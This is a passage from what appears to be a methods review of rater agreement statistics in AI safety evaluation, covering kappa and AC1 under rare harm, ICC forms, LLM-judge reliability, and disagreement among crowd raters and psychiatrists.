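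The AC1 formula is also biased when agreement is neither very high nor very low. Westover, Westover and Westover (2024) show this in *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model*, though they accept Gwet's account of guessing. Their own estimate sets chance agreement equal to the observed disagreement, which is 4% in the main table, and gives 0.96. This estimate depends only on how often the raters agree, so it has the same weakness with random flaggers.

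### Is a low kappa misleading when harm is rare?

Moons and Vandervieren report Gwet's objection that kappa's chance term treats every rating as a guess. If two raters each pass 94% of responses because 94% are plainly safe, kappa attributes most of their agreement to chance. Moons and Vandervieren reply by citing Kraemer and colleagues, who wrote in 2002 that high reliability is hard to achieve with any measure when the cases are very similar.

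Suppose the same two raters label several sets of responses, each with a different share of unsafe responses. In every set, each rater catches 90% of the unsafe responses and passes 95% of the safe ones, and their mistakes are independent.

| Truly unsafe | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 95% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.41 | 0.88 | 49% |
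| 1% | 90% | 0.13 | 0.89 | 15% |

The raters are equally skilled in every row, yet kappa falls from 0.72 to 0.13. This supports kappa's critics, who argue that a low kappa doesn't mean the raters are careless. But in the last row about 85% of a rater's flags are false alarms, which makes a flag nearly worthless as evidence about a particular response. Kappa falls as the flags become less reliable, while AC1 rises.

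When a safety effect is measured by counting rare events, the defenders of kappa have the better case. Suppose model A is truly unsafe 2% of the time and model B 1% of the time. These raters would flag 6.7% and 5.9%, so a twofold difference would look like an increase of about 15%. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* compared kappa with the amount by which misclassification shrinks an odds ratio in epidemiology. It concluded that kappa can sometimes indicate how far an estimated effect is from the truth, and not just how repeatable the ratings are. The comparison requires errors to be equally common in both groups. The article also warns about raters whose errors are not independent, since shared mistakes raise kappa without improving the estimate.

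AI safety studies differ on whether kappa is reliable when most ratings fall into one category. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* (2026), which covers chatbots talking to users with psychosis, adopts kappa on the grounds that most ratings were expected to be negative and that kappa is robust to such imbalance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha because imbalance can lower those two statistics or make them unstable. Reporting raw agreement as well is safer, since a reader can't tell from a low kappa alone whether the raters disagree a lot or the harm is rare.

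Researchers can also blame rarity for a low kappa that mostly reflects real disagreement. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians rated 50 responses with a kappa of 0.47 and an AC1 of 0.50. The paper attributes the modest kappa partly to an uneven base rate, but if that were the main problem, the two coefficients would be far apart, as in the last row of the table above. Values this close imply that the clinicians agreed on only about three-quarters of the responses, so most of the shortfall in kappa comes from real disagreement.

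A clearer alternative is to report agreement separately for flags and passes, as *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* recommends. In the main table, when one rater flags a response, the other also flags it 40 times out of 60, or 67%. When one passes a response, the other also passes it 920 times out of 940, or 98%. If each rater flagged half the responses and overall agreement stayed the same, both figures would be 96%. These percentages also depend on the base rate, but they show directly that the raters agree less on flags than on passes.

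### Verbal labels and long checklists

Many papers describe kappa values in words, using bands that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. Values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and above 0.80 "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the bands were arbitrary.

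The bands don't account for the base rate, so agreement among the raters who caught 90% of unsafe responses would fall from "substantial" to "slight" merely because the models they rated got safer. An evaluator can also get a better label by switching coefficients, since agreement in the main table is "substantial" by kappa but "almost perfect" by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* says that researchers should not use the bands for AC1, because its values aren't comparable with kappa's.

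Researchers do not always follow the Landis and Koch labels for kappa. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of mental health counselling by language models, an LLM judge agreed with expert annotators on 77.9% to 86.8% of responses, with kappas between 0.33 and 0.39. Those kappas are "fair" on the Landis and Koch scale, but the paper describes the result as strong alignment. Menzner and Leidner advise researchers to choose their main coefficient before seeing the results, and to publish raw agreement, the base rate and at least one other coefficient beside it.

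Checklists with many categories can also overstate agreement. In an example from Menzner and Leidner, three annotators marked sentences from news articles for 31 types of bias. On one sentence, the first annotator chose two types and the other two chose entirely different ones. Their agreement was still 89%, because all three had left most of the list blank. A safety policy with dozens of harm categories could produce the same result, and adding irrelevant categories would raise agreement further.

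### Forms of the intraclass correlation

When raters give scores, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in those scores that comes from the responses. Shrout and Fleiss described six forms of it in 1979, and McGraw and Wong expanded the list to ten in 1996. The forms differ mainly in three ways.

An evaluator has to say whether the same raters scored every response. If each response had its own raters, a one-way ICC is the only option, because the data can't separate severity from other error. If the same raters scored everything, a two-way ICC can treat severity separately. The evaluator then chooses between absolute agreement, which counts differences in severity as error, and consistency, which doesn't. In terms of variance components, the two-way forms for a single rater are:

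- absolute agreement = σ²(response) / [σ²(response) + σ²(rater) + σ²(residual)]
- consistency = σ²(response) / [σ²(response) + σ²(residual)]

Suppose two raters score five responses for harm on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Response 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rater 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The consistency ICC is 1.00, because the raters rank and space the responses identically. The absolute agreement ICC is 0.56, because Rater 2 always scores two points higher. The one-way ICC is 0.43. An evaluator could therefore report an ICC of 1.00 or 0.43 for the same ten scores, depending on which version they used.

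The relevant form depends on the claim, as with relative and absolute error in generalizability theory. If both raters score all of model A's and model B's responses, they will find the same difference in average harm, so the consistency form is appropriate. If the evaluator reports the share of responses that score 5 or more, Rater 1 counts one in five and Rater 2 counts three in five, so absolute agreement is the better guide.

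In McGraw and Wong's scheme, each two-way form has the same calculated value whether researchers treat the raters as random or fixed, but the value applies to other raters only if they treat the raters in the study as random. In their widely used 2016 guideline, Koo and Li therefore ask researchers to report the model, form and software they used, and the estimate with its confidence interval.

*Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions* (2024) points out that Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi can both be read as intraclass correlations. The base-rate paradox that affects kappa therefore has a counterpart when the ICC is used for scores.

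### Averages and narrow ranges

The third choice is whether the ICC describes one rater or an average of several. If a single rater's reliability is ρ, the reliability of an average of k raters is

kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of several raters. If a single rater's reliability is ρ = 0.38, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.65 and the average of nine has 0.85. The individual raters are no better in the larger group, but averaging nine ratings divides the error variance by nine while leaving the variation between responses unchanged.

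Both 0.38 and 0.85 can be correct, because 0.38 is the reliability of a single rater's scores and 0.85 is the reliability of the average of nine raters' scores. If nine raters score every response and the evaluator analyses their averages, the relevant figure is 0.85. It is 0.38 if nine raters score 100 responses in a pilot study and one rater then scores each of the remaining 5,000.

The formula also assumes that raters make independent errors, and like G-theory it can't detect a mistake they all share. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often LLM judges err on the same items when choosing the better of two responses. Among ten judges built on open-weight models, the average correlation between errors was 0.21, and the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier judges from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol,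 Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right about 92% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors correlated at 0.56. On a second benchmark, about safety, a majority vote of the three was right 68% of the time, slightly below the single-judge average of 71%.

An ICC also depends on how varied the responses are, just as a generalizability coefficient depends on how varied the models are. Suppose a rater's error variance on a five-point harm scale is 0.75, so a typical score is off by about 0.87 points. In a pilot study, the evaluator mixes flat refusals with detailed instructions for causing harm, and true harm has a variance of 2.25. The ICC is 2.25 / (2.25 + 0.75) = 0.75. In the main study, the evaluator compares two well-trained models whose responses are nearly all mild. The variance of true harm is now 0.25, so the ICC is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75) = 0.25. The ICC fell because the responses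 differ less in harm, even though the rater is as accurate as before.

An evaluator who quoted the pilot's 0.75 for the main study would overstate how well the rater can tell that study's responses apart, and one who saw only the 0.25 might discard a good rater.

### A reliability figure that describes the responses

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that some statistics can depend so heavily on the responses being judged that they reveal almost nothing about the judge. Classical test theory, the approach with a single error term that generalizability theory refined, appeals to people who use LLM judges because some of its statistics need only one run of one judge and no correct answers.

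Zhu wrote 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten points, and Zhu knew the correct verdict on every point from having written the answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged which points each answer contained. It returned usable verdicts for 180 answers and was wrong on 4.72% of the points.

One of the statistics was KR-20, the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, which measures how consistently a set of yes/no items ranks whatever is being scored. With K items, it is

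KR-20 = [K / (K − 1)] × [1 − (sum of the items' variances) / (variance of the total scores)]

This formula has no term for raters. Zhu computed it from the judge's verdicts and from the answer key, then computed two statistics for pass/fail decisions in the same way. The table gives the results for a pass mark of five out of ten.

| Statistic | Judge's verdicts | Answer key, with no errors |
|---|---|---|
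| KR-20 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Dependability index for the pass mark | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Pass/fail decisions that match the key | 0.93 | 1.00 |

A perfect scorer gets a KR-20 of 0.52 here and does slightly worse than the judge on the next two rows. Someone who read 0.52 as the judge's reliability would therefore have to reject the perfect scorer too. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates whether an answer would get the same pass or fail result with a different sample of checklist points. This has little to do with the judge, so it differs from the measure in the last row despite the similar name.

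In simulations, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20 went from 0.01 to 0.68. Two judges with error rates of 10% and 20% had almost the same KR-20, 0.45 and 0.46, when the second judge scored a more varied set of answers.

The two 0.52 values in the table match partly by luck. Independent errors at the judge's rate would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but this judge's errors clustered within answers and questions, which raised it again. Zhu also tested only one judge, on artificial answers unrelated to safety. But the main argument doesn't depend on these details. As with a G-study, data from one judge with one set of instructions can't separate the judge's contribution from the rest.

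Counting its errors against the answer key did describe the judge. The judge gave credit for 10.4% of the points that answers lacked and missed only 0.1% of the points they contained. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. Zhu recommends publishing both error rates and printing, beside any reliability coefficient, the value that the answer key itself would get.

Running the same judge repeatedly doesn't supply the missing information either. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, ran three small LLM judges 100 times on each item and computed McDonald's omega, another coefficient of internal consistency. At temperature 0, omega was 1 for every judge and benchmark, because identical outputs are perfectly consistent whether or not they are right. Norman and colleagues found that the judge Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability above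 0.95 but favoured one position about 69% of the time when comparing two answers, even though every answer appeared in both positions.

### High agreement around a false effect

Even a good kappa between a judge and an expert doesn't show how much of a measured safety effect comes from the judge. Suppose that in the earlier table of 1,000 responses, Rater 1 is an expert, Rater 2 is an LLM judge, and 500 responses came from each of two models. The expert flags 30 responses from each model, so there is no safety effect. The judge wrongly flags 20 safe responses and misses 20 unsafe ones. The table below shows two ways those 40 errors could be divided between the models.

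| | Model A flagged | Model B flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 6% | 6% | 0 points |
| Judge, errors spread evenly | 6% | 6% | 0 points |
| Judge, false alarms all on A and misses all on B | 10% | 2% | 8 points |

In both cases the judge agrees with the expert on 96% of responses, with a kappa of 0.65 and an AC1 of 0.95. Those coefficients use only the four cells of the combined table, which doesn't record which model wrote each response. A higher kappa would not have ruled out the problem either. In the version with half the responses flagged, kappa is 0.92, but the same 40 errors could turn equal rates of 50% into 54% and 46%, also a gap of 8 points.

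Raw agreement does limit how far the judge's measured gap between the models can be from the expert's. If each model contributes the same number of responses, the two gaps can differ by at most twice the disagreement rate, so a 4% disagreement rate allows an error of up to 8 points. To guarantee an error of less than 1 point, the judge would need to agree with the expert on more than 99.5% of responses. Most judges' errors partly cancel, so the actual error is usually smaller than this limit, but the agreement rate doesn't show how much smaller.

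Computing agreement separately for each model isn't enough. In the table's last row, the judge agrees with the expert on 96% of model A's responses and 96% of model B's. Kappa is 0.73 for A and 0.48 for B, which would suggest a problem with B alone, although the judge is wrong equally often about both. The evaluator has to count false alarms and misses separately for each model. The false gap in Chouldechova and colleagues' example, where the judge was equally accurate on two systems, has the same cause.

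ICCs also miss a rater's tendency to favor one model. They measure how well raters distinguish individual responses, and they don't separate that tendency from other variation in the ratings. A poor ICC doesn't prove that an effect is false, because differences in rater severity can lower the ICC but still cancel out when the same raters judge both models.

Arawjo used simulations to test whether high agreement protects researchers from false findings. The simulated LLM judges had various biases, such as a preference for longer responses, and the conditions they compared did not truly differ. On rating scales, false positives were most common when a weighted form of kappa or the absolute agreement ICC was between about 0.80 and 0.90. They fell to the expected 5% only when agreement exceeded 0.99. With yes/no ratings, higher kappas reduced the risk, but a false-positive rate of about 37% could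 still occur with a kappa of 0.81.

Unbiased judges kept the rate at about 5% throughout, so the false findings came from the bias. The peak probably occurs because random error lowers a judge's agreement with people and also widens the confidence interval, which can hide a small bias. So a more precise judge with the same bias agrees better with people and is more likely to produce a statistically significant difference between two equally safe models.

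## How much do human raters differ when they judge safety?

Evaluators usually check an LLM judge against human ratings, but people often disagree about what is unsafe. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) measured this disagreement by having 123 raters in the United States each rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Most annotation projects use three to five raters per conversation.

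Each rater answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and policy breaches. The researchers then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 supplied 36,400 overall ratings, of which just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

A "yes" to any question made the overall rating unsafe, and this rule magnifies small differences between raters. Suppose two raters read a harmless conversation, and the first has a 1% chance of a mistaken "yes" on each question while the second has a 2% chance. Over 16 independent questions, the first will call the conversation unsafe 15% of the time and the second 28%.

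Agreement among raters was low, even within demographic groups. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) calculated Krippendorff's alpha within each of five racial groups and got values from 0.145 to 0.215. Values were similar within age groups, and among men and women.

In-house trust and safety experts also labelled the conversations, and their labels differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of them. The experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe on 30%, and the reverse happened on only 4%. The unsafe rate is 26 percentage points higher with the experts' labels than with the majority vote. Random mistakes would have split more evenly between the two directions. These experts write the rating guidelines, so they may notice violations that other people miss, or they may have a lower threshold for calling a conversation unsafe.

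DICES can show that raters differ in severity and disagree about particular conversations, but it can't show whether some raters are harsher towards one model than towards another, because all 350 conversations came from one chatbot.

### Differences between groups of raters

Asian raters flagged 39.1% of the DICES conversations as unsafe, White raters 28.7% and all other raters 33.9%. If Asian raters had judged one model and White raters an equally safe one, the 10-point gap would have looked like a difference in safety between the models.

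White raters were also more lenient than Asian raters in a many-facet Rasch model, which estimates each rater's severity and each conversation's riskiness together. The difference was 1.05 on the log-odds scale (standard error 0.47) for conversations about gender and sex, the model's baseline topic. The gap appears to vary by topic, but only one of the dozen combinations of group and topic had a clearly significant result, which could be due to chance. Raters' age and gender made little difference.

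A standard error that large, with only 21 Asian and 25 White raters, implies that people within a group differ from one another by a standard deviation of about 1.5, which is more than the difference between the groups. If an average rater has a 30% chance of flagging a conversation, a rater one standard deviation stricter has a 66% chance, and a rater one standard deviation more lenient has a 9% chance.

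Racial composition has only a modest effect on how many conversations a large mixed panel flags. The DICES raters flagged about 34% of conversations. If each group kept its own flagging rate, a panel that was 60% White, 6% Asian and 34% from other groups would flag about 31%.

Prabhakaran and colleagues measured agreement rather than severity, dividing each group's agreement among its own members by its agreement with everyone else. A ratio above 1 suggests a shared outlook. The ratio ranged from 0.87 to 1.14 across racial groups. When they split those groups by gender, it ranged from 0.54 for Asian women to 1.26 for White men, who chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". But each of those two subgroups had only nine members. In the main DICES analysis, only two results remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests: the ratio for White men and the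 unusually high agreement between Latine women and other raters.

Measured agreement also depends on the statistic. White raters had the highest agreement when it was measured as the average share of raters who chose the most popular answer, but they tied for the lowest by alpha. This is probably the base-rate problem that affects kappa, because White raters flagged the fewest conversations and so agreed more often by chance.

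Where raters live may affect their judgments more than their race does within one country. Prabhakaran and colleagues ran the same analysis on social media posts that 4,309 people in 21 countries had rated for offensiveness. Agreement (alpha) was 0.143 among North Americans and 0.110 between North Americans and people from other regions, and the ratio between the two remained significant after the correction. Raters may judge chatbot answers differently from social media posts.

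Larger teams of raters give steadier results. In simulations that drew teams from the DICES raters, a reliability measure based on pairs of raters averaged 62% for teams of three and 70% for teams of ten. More diverse teams also scored higher, but they tended to be larger, so the simulations can't show that diversity itself helped.

### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

Even expert raters may disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health problems. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages, which tested for risks such as supporting suicidal thoughts, colluding with delusions or encouraging continued drug use.

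The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the rubric and discussing practice ratings. They then scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model wrote it. The table shows each psychiatrist's average on five of the factors and the absolute agreement ICC for a single rater.

| Factor (5 is best) | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
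| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 |

The other three factors had ICCs between these extremes. Researchers conventionally call an ICC below 0.40 poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised reliability to between 0.22 and 0.56.

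Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists afterwards and concluded that the three were applying different clinical philosophies. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, and generally passed those that couldn't. B worried that a safe but cold answer would make a person close the chat and not try again. C stressed cultural context, and gave high marks for boundaries only if the chatbot had explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Few responses did that, so C gave 92% of all responses a 2.

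In the paper's printed rubric, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C was the most lenient of the three psychiatrists on harm. The paper instead describes C's harm scores as the most alarmed and presents C as the strictest rater throughout. Each psychiatrist would therefore need a different severity correction for each factor.

Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, mostly because psychiatrist C gave 92% of all responses the same low score of 2. Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha as meaning that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. C gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that psychiatrist A scored 4, but this is close to C's rate for all responses.

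When two models are compared and all three psychiatrists rate both, C's low scores pull both averages down by about the same amount, so their effect largely cancels. But C would also find almost no difference between the models, so the average difference across the three psychiatrists would be only about two-thirds of what A and B found. The low ICC overstates how much the difference in severity affects the comparison, and it doesn't show that C's ratings shrink the measured difference.

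The psychiatrists also disagreed more about some models than others. Their boundary scores differed most on GPT-5, and their empathy scores differed much more on Grok-4 than on the other models. This could reflect a rater-by-model interaction, but the published tables don't give each psychiatrist's average for each model, so we can't tell whether the three would rank the models differently.

The psychiatrists' scores differed from their shared mean by an average of 0.60 points on responses about suicidal thoughts and 0.46 points on responses about ADHD. They disagreed about as much on responses about hallucinations as on those about suicidal thoughts.

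The study shows that qualified psychiatrists can disagree this much after a shared calibration session, and Jafari and colleagues present it as an "existence proof" of this. But it can't estimate how much psychiatrists in general disagree, because it had only three raters, all trained in the United States. The 95% interval for the ICC across all factors is narrow (0.245 to 0.293) because there were many ratings, and it doesn't account for the uncertainty from having only three psychiatrists. Each philosophy is also represented by only one rater, so the data can't separate C's cultural approach from C's personal habits.

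Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing* gives some further evidence that the three psychiatrists weren't unusual. It reports that the researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a professional meeting, who split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. In the same article, Jafari argues that averaging doesn't reach the truth when experts disagree, whether there are 3 of them or 1,000. Averaging can still estimate the profession's average opinion. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging about 32 psychiatrists' ratings would bring the reliability for boundaries to 0.75. Adding psychiatrists won't show whether that average is a sensible standard for a chatbot.

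### Why some studies find better agreement

Two other mental health studies found much higher agreement between raters. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested VERA-MH, an automated evaluation of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, the study of chatbots and psychosis, two people each made 448 judgments.

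| Study | Raters | What they filled in | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | Three psychiatrists | Eight 5-point scales | ICC 0.09 to 0.30 |
| Bentley and colleagues | Six clinicians | A 30-item form, giving one of four ratings on five dimensions | Alpha 0.77 |
| *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* | Two people without clinical training | Seven yes/no questions | Kappa 0.80 |

Expertise can't explain the pattern, since the two raters without clinical training had the highest figure. The coefficients aren't strictly comparable, and the studies differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but the rubrics are a likely one. On the VERA-MH form, raters answer questions about specific behaviour, such as whether the chatbot gave a 24-hour crisis resource. The psychosis study tested its questions on three practice cases and rewrote the questions that produced poor agreement. It cites earlier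 work in which raters answered a yes/no question written for each prompt and reached a kappa of 0.96.

A specific rubric can settle a dispute before the rating begins. Psychiatrists A and C disagreed about whether a chatbot has to say that it is an AI. The VERA-MH rubric classes failing to tell the user as "suboptimal but low potential for harm". On the psychiatrists' rubric, a 2 for boundaries meant "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", so a response with no disclaimer that doesn't overstep has no obvious place on the scale. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration would have helped, because C held a considered view. But separate questions about disclaimers and overstepping would probably have removed much of the disagreement over what the responses contained, leaving the psychiatrists to argue about how much a disclaimer matters.

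Training probably also increased agreement. Bentley and colleagues trained their clinicians and gave them feedback after every 30 conversations. Alpha was 0.81 for the first set and 0.77 over all three, so agreement didn't improve as the feedback continued, though it might have fallen further without the feedback. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, which also employs Bentley and colleagues, and clinicians from elsewhere might agree with them less.

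Alpha and ICC also depend on how widely the ratings are spread. The VERA-MH clinicians used the whole range, with 31% "best practice", 34% "suboptimal", 24% "high potential for harm" and 12% "not relevant". Pairs of clinicians disagreed on 17% of ratings. If they had put 90% of their ratings in one category and still disagreed on 17%, alpha would have been only about 0.09. The psychiatrists' harm scores, by contrast, clustered near the safe end of the scale, which must have lowered their ICCs, but this can't explain the 1.69-point gap between two psychiatrists' average scores for boundaries.

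Even with the better rubric, in more than a quarter of the VERA-MH disagreements between two clinicians, one chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm". The most severe problem a clinician ticks decides the rating on each dimension, so missing a single item can change the rating from worst to best.

High agreement within a rubric can also hide disagreement between rubrics. Suppose a chatbot offers practical coping steps to someone who is hearing voices. Under the psychosis rubric, any actionable advice counts against the response, because nobody has shown that chatbots can give such advice safely. Under the psychiatrists' rubric, only a tailored, step-by-step plan earns the top score for actionability, and VERA-MH lists evidence-based coping strategies under best practice. Raters could agree perfectly with each other on every rubric and still give the same answer opposite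 verdicts under different rubrics. If model A gives more advice than model B, the choice of rubric could decide which model looks safer.

### Is disagreement error or a difference of view?

Some disagreement is error. Aroyo and colleagues removed 15% of their raters for poor work, and the remaining ratings will also contain mistakes by people who were tired or hurried. Treating disagreement as noise makes most sense when a developer wants to know how often a model breaks a written policy. In that case, a rater who dislikes the policy and ignores it is wrong, even if sincere. Bentley and colleagues took a similar approach to the disagreement left in their study and called for clearer rubric definitions.

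As Jafari and colleagues summarize it, *Truth Is a Lie* (Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, 2015) argues that disagreement often reveals real ambiguity in the material, and that researchers lose this information when they reduce the ratings to one label. Prabhakaran and colleagues list work by Barbara Plank and co-authors among the research that treats disagreement as useful information rather than a sign of poor data. They add that a majority vote can erase the views of minorities. In a safety test, this could hide a real problem. If one in five users finds a type of response frightening and the rest don't mind it, a majority vote will label it harmless.

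Raters' comments support parts of both arguments. *Just a Strange Pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) studied 5,372 comments from 637 people who had rated AI-generated images for harm. Many gave reasons the form's categories didn't cover. They mentioned fear, sadness or disgust, and some found distorted faces disturbing where a developer would see a technical fault. These reactions are real, and another group of viewers might share them.

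Other comments showed that some raters judged the prompt behind the image, although the instructions told them to concentrate on the image. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." Such a view can be sincere and still be a measurement error, because if one rater scores the image and another scores the prompt, their disagreement doesn't show how harmful the image is. The comments may also overrepresent people with strong opinions, since a third of the raters left none.

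The wording of a question can create or remove a difference between groups. Wang and colleagues asked people to rate, from 0 to 4, how harmful they found each image and how harmful others would find it.

| Raters | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |

Black and White raters differed by 0.39 points when judging harm to themselves and by 0.19 when judging harm to others. The gaps between women and men were 0.21 and 0.08. If an evaluator asks only "How harmful is this?", each rater has to choose whose harm to consider, and some of the measured difference between groups may come from that choice.

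Asking people to rate some responses again would help separate error from opinion, because they are more likely to repeat a considered view than a careless mistake. But someone who misunderstands the instructions will also give consistent ratings, so the evaluator needs to ask for reasons as well. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to distinguish sincere beliefs from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items in their data.

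### When more than one answer is defensible

A single careful rater can also find two answers reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares forced-choice questions, which make the rater pick either "safe" or "unsafe", with response-set questions, which let the rater select every answer that seems reasonable, including both.

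Their model of a rating has three parts. It starts with the answers that each rater would consistently endorse when working carefully, which they call the stable response set. Error can change this, for example when a tired rater overlooks an answer. Finally, a forced choice makes a rater who accepts both answers pick one. For a single response, the model is

share choosing each answer = F × E × θ

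Here θ lists the share of raters with each stable response set. The matrix E contains the error probabilities, and F contains the probabilities of picking each answer from a given set.

Suppose 100 people rate a response without making any errors, and 30 choose "unsafe". The other 70 might all think only "safe" is reasonable, or 40 might think so while 30 accept both answers but choose "safe" when they can give only one. The forced-choice results are identical, but the share of raters who consider "unsafe" reasonable is 30% in the first case and 60% in the second. If the evaluator counts a response as unsafe when at least half the raters consider that label reasonable, this response counts as unsafe only in the second case.

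Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even when raters make no errors, forced-choice ratings can't recover the full distribution of views unless the form has an option for every set of answers a rater could find reasonable. One solution is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it when both answers are reasonable. The "unsure" option in DICES isn't quite the same, because raters may choose it when they don't know enough to judge.

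This problem can change a safety effect even when the same raters judge both models. In the next example, every rater agrees that 10% of each model's responses are clearly unsafe. They also agree that 20% of model A's responses and 5% of model B's are borderline, meaning they could reasonably be labeled safe or unsafe.

| How raters label borderline responses | Model A unsafe | Model B unsafe | Effect |
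|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Half safe, half unsafe | 20% | 12.5% | 7.5 points |
| Always unsafe | 30% | 15% | 15 points |

No rater in any row makes a mistake or treats the two models differently, but the effect still ranges from 0 to 15 points because model A gives more borderline responses. Anthropic's conservative grading of harm-reduction advice, which produced most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, may be an example. If evaluators report clearly unsafe and borderline responses separately, readers can see which produced the effect.

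In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, decisions to allow or block a response based on one person's rating differed from the whole population's decision for 30% of responses. The estimated rate of unsafe responses was also lower when raters had to pick one answer (forced choice) than when they could pick every answer they considered reasonable (response sets). Rater error had little effect on which LLM judge appeared best, but it could distort the estimated unsafe rate, especially when the errors favoured one answer.

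The later conference version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial LLMs. It reports that judges chosen through the usual forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using response sets.

The model assumes that all raters are equally prone to error and resolve borderline cases in the same way. That is doubtful for small expert panels. Rater C used a rule about disclaimers to decide nearly every boundary score, while rater A had no such rule. With three raters, replacing one could noticeably change how the panel handles borderline responses.

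### Which people should the result speak for?

Before collecting ratings, an evaluator has to decide whose judgment the ratings should represent. Guerdan and colleagues include this decision in their framework by defining a population of raters, such as all of a system's users in a region or all licensed radiologists. The choice also determines what counts as an error. A rating based on a personal standard is a mistake if the population is trained staff applying a company's policy, but it is part of the result if the population is the product's users.

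To support a claim about how users experience a chatbot, an evaluator needs raters who resemble those users, including people in other countries if the product is available there. The 104 DICES raters all lived in the United States, and the researchers aimed for equal numbers in each combination of age and racial group. That makes groups easier to compare, but the sample doesn't mirror the American population. For a claim about clinical safety, the evaluator needs clinicians with different training and outlooks, and probably more than three. If the evaluator can recruit only from one company or one specialty, the claim should be limited to people like those raters.

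Changing the mix of raters can change a comparison between two models if some groups find a different safety gap between the models than others do. If every group finds the same gap, the mix hardly matters, even when some groups are stricter. But suppose one group rates model A 4 points less safe than model B, and another rates it 4 points safer. A panel with equal numbers from each group will find no difference on average, and a panel with three-quarters from the first group will find A less safe by 2 points, although neither average matches either group's view.

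## How much does a result change when the LLM judge changes?

Several researchers have run a second LLM judge over existing responses, which is faster and cheaper than recruiting a second panel of clinicians. Because the responses stay the same, any change in the result comes from the judging.

### Three judges on one safety test

Messing took 36 prompts from AILuminate, which covers 12 kinds of hazard, and gave them to four models: Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat v3.1. Three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) decided whether each of 141 answers was safe. Each judge rated every answer eight times for each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures, for a total of about 50,000 verdicts.

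The judges rated answers "safe" 94% of the time. Most of the variation came from a few borderline answers, where the judges disagreed about whether a refusal was adequate. The table shows how much each source contributed to the variation in single verdicts and to the uncertainty in the test's average safe rate.

| Source | Single verdicts | Average safe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Judges disagree about particular answers | 44.2% | 16.7% |
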